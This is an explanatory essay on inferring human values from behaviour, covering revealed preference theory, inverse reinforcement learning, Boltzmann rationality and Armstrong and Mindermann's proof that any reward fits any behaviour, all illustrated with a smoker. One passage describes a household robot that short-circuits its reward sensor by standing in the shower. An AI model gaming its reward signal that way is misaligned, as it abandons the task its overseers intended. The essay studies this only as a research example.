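# Does observed human behaviour reveal ethical values or only preferences?

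## Behaviour, preferences and values: the terms of the question

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. Economists have used the idea since 1938, mostly to study shoppers. Since 2000, computer scientists have used a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers a set of wants that would explain them. Some proposals in artificial intelligence would use this method to teach a machine what humans value, because people find their values hard to write down, while examples of their behaviour are plentiful. But people also often make mistakes, give in to things they have resolved against, and do things they think are wrong, which makes it harder to infer their values from their actions.

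A smoker says she wants to quit, but she lights a cigarette nine times out of ten when she could. Smoking ranks first in her conduct and last in her stated preference, which is a ranking of options, or a description of what matters, that a person gives in words. Neither ranking is itself an ethical value, which is a standard by which a person judges conduct, including her own, as right or wrong. A person can hold such a standard and fail to act on it. The smoker may want to quit only because of her cough. But she may also think it wrong to smoke in the same room as her baby, and still do it on a cold evening. Her conduct that evening would then not show an ethical value she holds.

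### Revealed preference

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in the journal *Economica* in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by saying that people maximise their utility, the satisfaction they get from what they consume. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that when anyone asked what utility was, economists replied that people would presumably not have behaved as they did unless doing so maximised their satisfaction. Without the idle term, the theory reduces to "people do what they do", though he admitted to exaggerating a little. He wanted a version that could turn out false, so he asked what pattern of prices and purchases should never occur if a shopper spends a limited income so as to end up as well off as possible. He found the answer while arguing with one of his teachers, and it involves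 only two shopping trips.

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and apples. In week 1 a loaf costs 2 and a bag of apples costs 1. In week 2 the prices are swapped.

| | Loaves | Bags of apples | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket A | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Basket B | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

In week 1 she buys basket A for 10. She could have had basket B for 8 and left it on the shelf, so she reveals a preference for A over B. If in week 2 she buys basket B for 10, with A on offer for 8, she reveals the opposite preference. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids that pair of purchases. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe it as a test of the simplest form of the hypothesis that people maximise utility. Write p₁ and p₂ for the prices in the two weeks, a and b for the two different baskets she buys, and p·a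 for the cost of basket a at prices p. Then the axiom reads:

if p₁·a ≥ p₁·b, then p₂·a > p₂·b.

If a shopper bought a when she could have afforded b, then to be consistent she must have been unable to afford a when she bought b. Many switches between baskets meet this condition. If bread had risen to 3 in week 2 while apples stayed at 1, basket A would have cost 14 and basket B 10, and a shopper who spent 10 on B would have been consistent.

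It can take more than two shopping trips to catch an inconsistency, because a shopper might reveal a preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. The economist Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom in 1950 to rule out such cycles, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat addressed the realistic case where an observer has only a finite list of purchases. According to Afriat's theorem, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand present it, if the list passes a slightly relaxed form of Houthakker's test, there is a utility function on which every purchase was at least as good as anything else the shopper could have bought for the money. If the list fails, no such function exists.

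But the theorem covers only shoppers for whom some slightly different basket would always be better. Alan Isaac points out in lecture notes on the theory that, without this condition, any purchases would pass the test, because the shopper might be indifferent between all baskets. The assumption is mild and raises little concern in a study of groceries. Still, purchase records cannot establish it, so even this very austere theory of choice requires the observer to assume something about the shopper's preferences.

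Samuelson liked this arithmetic because it doesn't refer to anything in the shopper's head. He opened the 1938 article by observing that economists had discredited utility as a psychological concept, and that without the psychology it gave only a circular explanation of behaviour. He complained that even the newest theories showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he planned to define preference by choice and so do without mental states altogether, but economists have largely declined to follow him that far. How far Samuelson himself went is disputed. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) reviews his early papers and concludes that he was not a behaviourist.

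The two ways of understanding a preference lead to different diagnoses of the smoker. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) call them behaviourism and mentalism, and defend the second. Behaviourists hold that preferences only redescribe what people do. Mentalists hold that preferences are real but unobservable, like electrons, and that choices are evidence about them. On the behaviourist reading, the smoker prefers smoking, and it is meaningless to ask whether she *really* wants to smoke. On the mentalist reading, she might not want to, and her conduct could mislead an observer. Anyone who worries about a gap between choice and want is therefore already assuming mentalism, because behaviourism leaves no room for one.

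Consistent choices do not show whether a smoker approves of her smoking. When Samuelson returned to the subject in 1948, he wrote that the "individual guinea-pig" reveals his preference pattern by his behaviour in the market, provided he has a consistent one. A smoker meets this condition if her purchases of tobacco and groceries are consistent with one another at every set of prices, whatever she thinks of herself afterwards. The economist Amartya Sen made the related objection that people sometimes choose out of commitment and against their own preference.

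### Inverse reinforcement learning

Shoppers' receipts record one kind of choice under one kind of limit, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies to almost any activity. IRL treats wants as hidden quantities that a program estimates from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it alongside a branch of econometrics whose mathematics is much the same but was developed independently.

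The description starts from states, the situations a person may be in (evening, a packet of cigarettes on the table), and actions, the things she can do there (light up, or leave it). Her policy is the full rule for what she does, or how likely she is to do it, in every situation. Her reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the program searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but few other tasks. Rawat and Rust borrow the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, tasks for which nobody knows quite what numbers to write.

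Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which they trace to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, infers rewards from behaviour. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a program used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Route choice is an easy case, because few drivers keep taking a route they are trying to give up.

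One can put the backward step as an application of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Write R for a candidate reward function and D for the record of what the person did:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the prior, the probability the observer gives to R before seeing anything. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with those wants would have produced that record. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(D), a constant that makes the posteriors add up to one, gives the posterior P(R | D), the revised probability. The program thus shifts probability towards the candidates for R that would have predicted the behaviour well.

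The likelihood requires a theory of how the person chooses. If the observer assumes that she always takes the option with the higher reward, then the one cigarette in ten that she refuses rules out every reward function on which smoking is better, and the nine she smokes rule out every one on which abstaining is better. The only reward functions left are those on which she is exactly indifferent, which is absurd. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in econometrics, where a model that assumes people always choose the best option cannot explain why people in the same observed state do different things.

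The usual repair is the Boltzmann model, or Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the options a′ open to her. Better options are likelier, but worse ones still occur. The number β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always taking the best option. (Rawat and Rust write the same rule with a parameter σ that equals 1/β.) When an action has consequences later on, the full model puts in place of R(a) the reward now plus the expected reward to come, with later rewards discounted. For the smoker, let R(a) cover everything she has at stake in the choice, future cough included. People may also shrink the later part more than they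 would on reflection, which is present bias.

The formula allows several explanations of the tenth occasion, when she left the packet alone. Economists usually derive it by supposing that each option carries an extra, fluctuating reward that the person sees and the observer does not. On that account she made no mistake. Perhaps she had a sore throat that evening, and abstaining was best. In the IRL literature, as Rawat and Rust read it, the formula comes from adding a term to the reward that favours varied behaviour for its own sake. Many who use the Boltzmann model treat the less likely choices as errors. All these accounts predict the same frequencies, but they differ on whether refusing the cigarette was wise or a mistake, and someone trying to help her would want to know which it was.

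### What nine cigarettes in ten can fix

The smoker has two options, so the Boltzmann formula becomes very short. Let Δ be the reward gap, R(smoke) − R(abstain). Dividing the probability of smoking by the probability of abstaining gives

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = exp(βΔ).

She smokes nine times for every once that she abstains, so exp(βΔ) = 9, and βΔ = ln 9, or about 2.2.

The record shows only that she smokes on nine occasions in ten, which is consistent with different values of β, a measure of how closely she follows her wants, and different gaps between the rewards of smoking and not smoking. If β is 1, the gap is 2.2. If β is 10, the gap is only 0.22, so she mildly prefers smoking and reliably acts on that preference. If β is 0.1, the gap is 22, so she wants the cigarette badly but still leaves it one time in ten because her choices are mostly noise. Adding the same amount to both rewards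 doesn't change how often she smokes, since only the difference enters the formula.

Watching her for longer would soon settle the product βΔ, but not β and Δ separately. If she smokes on nine of ten occasions, that record is about twice as probable under a product of ln 9 as under a product of ln 3, which would have her smoking three times in four. After a hundred occasions in the same proportion, it is about 1,400 times as probable. But the pairs (β = 1, Δ = 2.2) and (β = 10, Δ = 0.22) have the same product and give every possible record exactly the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at their prior value however many occasions we observe. The product is identifiable, meaning that enough data of this kind would single out its value, but its factors are not.

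The factors matter when someone acts on the estimate. Suppose a friend offers the smoker a bar of chocolate if she doesn't smoke tonight. Chocolate played no part in her earlier choices, and it is worth 1 to her on the same scale of reward. If the gap is 0.22, she is better off skipping the cigarette and taking the chocolate, but if it is 22, she is much better off smoking. An assistant that had learned only from her behaviour would have to guess which gap is correct.

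Other kinds of choice can narrow things down. Suppose a charge of one euro per cigarette lowers her rate to three in four. The product has then fallen from ln 9 to ln 3, which is half. If β has stayed the same and each euro takes away the same amount of reward, the cigarette is worth two euros to her, because one euro removed half the gap. Such estimates are useful and common in economics, but they depend on both assumptions and leave open whether the value comes from craving or considered judgement.

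The ambiguity gets worse without the Boltzmann model's restriction that β be zero or more, because β = −1 with a gap of −2.2 then fits the smoker's record as well as anything else. On this reading, she wants to abstain and systematically does the thing she wants less. That seems implausible as a general theory of people, but it is not obviously wrong for an addict on a bad day, and it agrees with what the smoker says about herself. The record alone cannot rule it out, so the modeller does so by assuming beforehand that people tend to do what they want. A general proof goes much further. It shows that any reward function fits any policy if the planner can be chosen freely, where the planner is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including errors and biases.

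Rawat and Rust count among the basic problems shared by economists and computer scientists the fact that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A program can avoid this problem by copying the policy without inferring rewards, a technique called imitation learning. Such a program could forecast the smoker's evenings very accurately, but it would not represent what she wants. If it made her decisions for her, it would choose to smoke nine times in ten.

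### Three steps from behaviour to values

The phrase "learning values from behaviour" covers at least three separate inferences, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

An observer who watches the smoker must first infer what she wants from what she does. The ambiguity between β and Δ arises at this step, as do present bias and every other way in which behaviour can misrepresent wants. Mathematical proofs about which rewards fit which behaviour are relevant here. So are simulations in which researchers build an artificial chooser with known wants and flaws, then check whether a program recovers the wants. Data from online platforms are also relevant, because researchers can compare what people click on with what they say they would like to see.

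Even if that inference succeeds, and the observer knows exactly how much the smoker wants the cigarette and how much she wants to quit, the observer still has to get from what she wants to what she thinks is right. A person can want something she thinks is wrong, or have no desire to do what she thinks is her duty. On a cold evening, the smoker by the cot may want to smoke indoors, have no conflicting wants, and still judge that she is doing wrong. Adding more wants to the reward function does not obviously capture that judgement, because a standard for criticising one's own conduct is different in kind from another desire that influences it. Philosophers' arguments about weakness of will, which is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best, concern this step from wants to moral judgements. Experimenters have also studied it by asking people what would be right and then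 observing what they do when acting rightly requires a sacrifice. Work on programs that learn from moral demonstrations also concerns this step, although a demonstrator may be showing what she approves of, what she would do, or what she thinks the experimenter would like to see. People's own statements are evidence of both their wants and their moral judgements, though this evidence has its own faults.

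The last step goes from what a person thinks is right to what is right. Many parents in 1950 smoked over their baby's cot and saw nothing wrong with it. Someone who understood those parents' wants and convictions perfectly would have correctly concluded that they had no objection. Some philosophers hold that right and wrong depend on what people would approve of if they were fully informed and had thought carefully. Their view narrows the gap between what people think is right and what is right, but doesn't close it, because the parents of 1950 lacked the information. No survey or record of conduct, however long, is enough for this step. A machine that had got every earlier step right would have learned what people believe about right and wrong, but whether to act on those beliefs would still be a moral question.

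## Proof that any set of wants fits any behaviour

The smoker's record determined the product of her rationality coefficient and her reward gap, but not either value separately. It determined the product only because the Boltzmann model assumes a specific relation between wants and behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) removed that assumption and proved that every possible reward function is then compatible with every possible behaviour. They also argued, relying partly on a conjecture, that a preference for simple explanations does not resolve this ambiguity.

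### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns: her reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and her planner p, which takes a reward function as input and produces a policy as output. If π is her policy, a planner and a reward function are compatible with it when

p(R) = π.

The observer in this set-up knows π perfectly, so he can predict what the smoker will do in any situation. He also knows how the world responds to her actions. Watching her for longer would therefore not help him work out anything he still doesn't know.

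The policies in the paper are deterministic, with one action for each state. A footnote extends the results to behaviour that looks random, because a state can include everything that has happened to the person so far. The results would therefore still apply if the smoker left the packet alone every tenth evening and smoked on the other nine.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof, which the authors call trivial, is to let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. So whether the smoker longs to quit, loves every cigarette, or cares only about the colour of her lighter, some planner maps that want to smoking on nine evenings and skipping the tenth.

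A planner that ignores its input looks like cheating. But an observer who wants to exclude it needs some view about which planners people might have, and her policy doesn't contain one. The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To say how probable her behaviour would be if she had the wants R, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. Without P(p), the probability he gives each planner beforehand, the likelihood has no value and the calculation cannot start. Assuming Boltzmann rationality amounts to putting all of P(p) on one small family of planners. The theorem has a second half that shows how much this helps: if the observer fixes a planner that is capable of producing π at all, at least one reward function goes with it, and usually many others drop out.

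### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that doesn't know the smoker's wants might still hope to find a course of action that does tolerably well under all of them. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the reward that a course of action forgoes. Write σ for the policy the assistant follows, V(σ, R) for the total reward it can expect to produce if R is what she wants, and V*(R) for the total under the best possible policy. Then

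Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R).

Whatever σ the assistant picks, there is a reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have on any reward function:

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R).

This bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive their reward through a faulty channel. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If the sensor could be faulty in any way, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, which is 1 − R when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A suitably different fault in the channel makes the two look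 identical, so the robot cannot learn which is true. Over t steps, the rewards it collects under R and under 1 − R always add up to t.

Suppose an assistant controls the smoker's cigarettes for ten evenings. If she wants to smoke, an evening with a cigarette is worth 1 and an evening without is worth 0. If she wants to abstain, these values are reversed. An assistant that hands over the packet on k evenings has a regret of 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. One of these is always at least 5, and either can reach 10. Splitting the evenings equally is the safest policy because it limits the regret to 5, but it gives her what she wants on only half the evenings.

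Under the bound, even the most cautious assistant has to risk half the maximum regret, which is less than the "near-maximal" regret described in the paper's introduction. An assistant that commits to one reward function can do worse, for example by supplying ten cigarettes to someone who wants none. NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its referees' comments on an earlier draft. One referee thought that this part added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and advised emphasising simplicity instead.

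### Five accounts of one smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann build three pairs of a planner and a reward function, which they call degenerate because they fit any policy and are obviously useless as accounts of anyone's wants. The first combines the indifferent planner, p_π, from the proof of Theorem 1, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy planner, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward and is paired with R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner, −p_g, takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and is paired with −R_π.

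They also show how to reverse any pair. For a planner p, define −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R), so that −p changes the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. If p(R) = π, then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Suppose a friend of the smoker has a sensible explanation of her behaviour, which is that she wants to quit but usually gives in to craving. The reverse of this explanation fits her behaviour just as well.

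| Planner | Reward function | The smoker on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, p_π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and smokes on schedule anyway |
| Greedy, p_g | 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | She wants a cigarette on nine evenings, wants none on the tenth, and is right every time |
| Anti-greedy, −p_g | −1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | She does what she wants less on every single evening |
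| The friend's, p | High for quitting, low for smoking | She wants to quit and usually gives in |
| The friend's reversed, −p | High for smoking, low for quitting | She wants to smoke, plans as if she wanted to quit, and usually fails at that |

Reversal also explains why, in the Boltzmann model, β = −1 with a gap of −2.2 fitted the smoker's record as well as β = 1 with a gap of 2.2. Since exp(β × (−R)) = exp((−β) × R), the two accounts give every choice the same probability, for any number of options in any situation, so no further choice she makes can show which account is right.

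Charging her one euro per cigarette, which earlier seemed to measure how much she values smoking, doesn't rule out the reversed account. Suppose the charge again lowers her rate to three in four. On the ordinary account, it cut the gap from 2.2 to 1.1 because she dislikes paying. On the reversed account, it moved the gap from −2.2 to −1.1. She enjoys paying, so the charge made smoking more attractive to her, and she smokes less because she acts against her wants. Nobody would believe this, because everyone assumes people would rather keep their money. But her purchases don't establish that, since a reversed planner explains them too.

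### Ambiguities that further observation removes

Researchers knew before Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour can leave a reward function undetermined, but the ambiguities they knew of were either harmless or resolvable. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide them into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability concerns only the units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same conduct in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so choosing between them matters no more than choosing whether to give a price in dollars or cents. Experimental unidentifiability arises when reward functions that differ in more than their units recommend the same conduct in the one environment where someone has observed the person. Observing her in other environments can resolve this. Amin and Singh prove that if the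 experimenter can freely decide which actions lead to which states, a small number of well-chosen environments settles everything except the units. The exception is that no number of experiments can rule out that the person is indifferent to every outcome, because an indifferent person can behave in any way, including the way a person with definite wants behaves.

Noisy choosers raise a further problem, because an observer may confuse what they want now with what they want later. The smoker might light up for the pleasure of it, or to spare herself a morning of withdrawal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much room this leaves. With five situations and two actions in each, a reward function consists of ten numbers, but her behaviour supplies only five independent frequencies, so five numbers are free. They correspond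 to v(s), how good it is for her to be in each situation s. For any choice of v there is exactly one reward function that produces her policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is 1/β, γ is the discount factor she applies to rewards for each step of delay, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone act on the same wants under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards up to a constant. A nicotine patch would give the smoker a second environment if it prevented morning withdrawal whether or not she had smoked the night before. Pleasure would be the better explanation if she kept smoking as much with the patch, but if she nearly stopped, she had been smoking to avoid withdrawal.

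These solutions assume that the planner is known. Amin and Singh assume that the person always acts optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume that she is a Boltzmann chooser whose λ the observer already knows. Current textbook treatments do much the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same freedom to choose v for someone who follows a Boltzmann-type rule, and describes how econometricians and computer scientists remove it with a further convention. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity appears when the planner is unknown as well as the wants. A second environment doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a planner that can ignore or reverse someone's wants at home can also do so when she wears a patch.

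Knowing the planner is not always enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who do not discount later rewards by the same factor for every step of delay, such as a smoker with present bias. It proves that inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover enough about these people's rewards to identify the best policy for them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the remaining ambiguity for each standard model of choice. They think the real relation between preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

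### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit the same data. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, and a sensible person draws the smooth one. Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits, is how people usually get around results like Theorem 1. One might expect it to exclude a planner that ignores wants and a reward function tailored to each evening.

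To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of x in some chosen computer language. An observer with a simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability before seeing any evidence. In the usual version, each extra bit halves a program's probability.

They first argue that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function is an easy operation that yields the policy. They then argue that the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. Given a program for π, the indifferent planner needs only an added instruction to ignore the input and run that program. R_π needs an added instruction to return 1 if the program would take the given action and 0 if not, and the greedy planner is a short loop that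 finds the largest number in a list. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. If the smoker's policy takes a million bits, and applying the planner or building any one of the degenerate pairs adds at most 50, then no compatible pair is shorter than 999,950 bits and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,050.

All this depends on the computer language. In a language designed for the purpose, the single symbol 0 could stand for the friend's account of the smoker, while every other account took pages. The complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as one likes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if converting any compatible pair into a degenerate pair, or into its own reverse, adds at most c bits. Two results follow:

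- Proposition 7: in a c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy.
- Proposition 8: in such a language, the complexity of a pair and that of its reverse differ by at most c bits.

They leave it to intuition how small c should be, and they admit that nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable. This is a gap in the formal argument, but it probably doesn't give much reason to reject the conclusion.

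The two propositions don't apply to a programming language only if loops and minus signs take a lot of code to write in it, or if it has the sensible account built in. Building in that account means making an assumption about the smoker.

The words "within c bits" raise a bigger difficulty, because c may be large. When each bit halves the probability, an account that is 20 bits shorter than its rival starts out about a million times as probable. Proposition 7 therefore allows the friend's account to be the simplest of all and far more probable than the degenerate pairs. The referee who thought little of the regret bound also complained that the results would mean little if the constant were large, and that the earlier draft gave no upper limit for it.

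Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Penalising slow programs could count against the greedy pair, which has to run the smoker's policy once for every action it evaluates. But an appendix to the paper shows that the indifferent pair avoids this penalty, and that the other two avoid it if planners can read a reward function's program as well as its output. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because the greedy planner and the zero reward function are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the two to be equally complex also fails, because one could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

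### Is the sensible account really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that Occam's razor picks the wrong account also depends on the claim that a reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest one. They call a pair "reasonable" if it is compatible with human judgements about rationality. They label the claim a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments, because anyone who could define "reasonable" formally would already have solved most of the problem.

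They argue first that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about error. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner has to include this tendency and also specify how strong it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it varies from person to person. The indifferent and greedy pairs contain no such information, because in them nobody ever falls short of what she wants.

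They add that judgements about error depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of choice, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable account of the smoker would therefore contain information about the person who wrote it, in addition to the information in the smoker's policy. Finally, they argue that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate aims from errors.

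These arguments show that a reasonable account is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. The smoker's policy is also enormously complex, and something in her brain produces it. If her brain does this through wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour may well include both. The friend's account would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they have to contain a program for her policy. The account does contain information that her policy lacks, but this doesn't settle the matter, because every program that generates her behaviour fixes some details that the behaviour leaves open. However, there is little reason to expect a brain to divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. If it doesn't, any such division adds to the shortest program, which makes the conjecture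 more likely to be true. The conjecture is plausible but unproven. One referee objected that the draft involved no human subjects. A theorem needs none, but the objection has some force against the conjecture.

The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. An instruction to pick the smallest number is as short as an instruction to pick the largest, so an observer who chose the friend's account for its simplicity would have little reason to prefer it to its reverse. If the reverse were true, a good assistant would press cigarettes on a woman who is trying to quit.

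### Looking inside the head

Kolmogorov complexity treats the smoker as a box that turns situations into actions, and someone who opened the box might find out which account is true. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that this could work, and give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings and has a full house, which only an opponent with the two remaining tens could beat. Bob has been betting as if he had them, and Alice calls. She may want his money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. She takes the same action in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites.

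If Alice ran on a program, its code could reveal whether she wanted to win or lose. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance. A brain has no labels, so a scientist would have to decide which activity counts as a belief, which as a want and which as a mistake. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong thought even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

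Even a complete understanding of an agent's program can leave open what the agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post in which Armstrong set out an early version of the argument, describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press another button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch resembles coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an unwelcome obligation. Or the switch may simply change what it enjoys. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose wants change over time. Two cases can have the same formal structure and still require opposite judgements about which of the person's wants should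 count.

### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless infer one another's aims constantly, and often agree. The smoker's friend can easily see that the smoker wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share some starting beliefs, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they could not have got from observation alone. They call these beliefs about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, normative assumptions. One example is the assumption that people prefer keeping their money to losing it. Listening to the smoker does not remove the need for such assumptions, because what she says is also part of her policy.

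The reply explains how people can agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. Neighbours who share an assumption will agree about the smoker even if the assumption is false. Still, economists also have to assume something, and they choose what to hold fixed according to what they want to learn. Rawat and Rust note that in some cases researchers can treat the reward as known and infer beliefs instead. They mention a player about to serve, for whom winning the game counts as 1 and losing as 0. This assumption is safe for most players but would be wrong for one who was trying to lose.

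Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought", David Hume's point that facts about how things are don't imply how they ought to be without some further premise. They treat behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison fits in one respect, because an observer needs a standard for the smoker's conduct to call her ninth cigarette a mistake, and the conduct doesn't provide it. But on the mentalist view, what the smoker wants is itself a fact about her, and knowing it would not tell an observer whether she thinks it wrong to smoke beside the cot.

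## What assumptions about human rationality can and cannot add

Anyone who infers the smoker's wants from her behaviour has to assume something about her planner, and changing a single number in that assumption can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a cigarette gives her pleasure worth 5 tonight and has a cost later, in coughing and poor sleep. If she has present bias, she gives the later cost only a fraction κ of the weight she would give it on reflection. The gap that drives her choice is then

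choice gap = pleasure − κ × later cost,

while the balance on reflection is simply the pleasure minus the later cost. With β = 1, a choice gap of 2.2 makes her smoke nine times in ten, and many combinations of κ and cost produce that gap.

| κ | Later cost | Choice gap | Balance on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.56 | 5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.25 | 11.2 | 2.2 | −6.2 |

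All four rows fit her record equally well. If κ is 1, she wants to smoke, and a good assistant would leave her alone. If κ is 0.5, she loses 0.6 with every cigarette, and a good assistant would help her quit. An analyst who chooses κ is therefore also deciding what she values.

Other choices could narrow κ down. Suppose she has to decide on Monday whether to smoke on Friday. The pleasure and the harm both lie in the future, so present bias shrinks both. With κ = 0.5 the gap becomes 0.5 × (5 − 5.6) = −0.3, and she would choose to smoke only about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if κ = 1. An observer could estimate κ from the difference if her pleasure and the harm stay the same and she makes no other kind of error. But the estimate shows only that she weighs the later harm differently on Monday and on Friday. To call Friday's weighting a mistake, the observer has to assume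 that Monday's is right. Most people would, but someone who thinks people plan too austerely might accept Friday's instead.

Two machine-learning researchers, Steinhardt and Evans, calculated what happens when a program's model of a person leaves out present bias. In their example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. One program modelled her as acting optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, because a rational person who cared would have started on day one. When she did the work, its estimate went back to roughly where it had begun, because its model could account for the whole sequence only as noise. Another program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience that makes people put off unpleasant tasks, and never gave such a high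 probability to Alice not caring.

### Four kinds of normative assumption

The most direct way to fill the gap is to assume a fixed error model, for example that people follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and κ = 0.5. This picks out one row of the table, under which an assistant should help the smoker quit. Psychologists could test part of the model by checking whether people's choices shift with delay as it predicts, though even there the evidence is loose, because published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary fairly widely. But no experiment can establish that the shift is an error, so the modeller has to defend that part on other grounds.

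A less specific assumption is that people are nearly rational, without specifying which mistakes they make. It rules out planners that reverse or ignore the smoker's wants. But it also favours κ = 1, because in that row of the table she makes no systematic mistake. Taken to its limit, the assumption leads back to Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, under which a person wants whatever she does. Someone would have to say how close to rational people are and show that they are that close in the case at hand. Near-rationality is plausible for a commuter choosing a route, but the smoker herself denies that she is nearly rational about smoking.

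An observer could instead assume that people are rational, or err in a measurable way, in tasks where their aims are already known. He might watch the smoker play chess for prize money, estimate her planner from her blunders, and then use that planner to interpret her smoking. The advantage is that he fits the planner to known rewards instead of guessing planner and reward together. But he has to show that she was trying to win and, which is much harder, that she plans her evenings as she plans her chess. If she handled money with κ = 0.9 and he applied that figure to her smoking, he would put the later harm of a cigarette at about 3.1 and conclude that she was right to smoke, even though her κ for nicotine could be 0.5.

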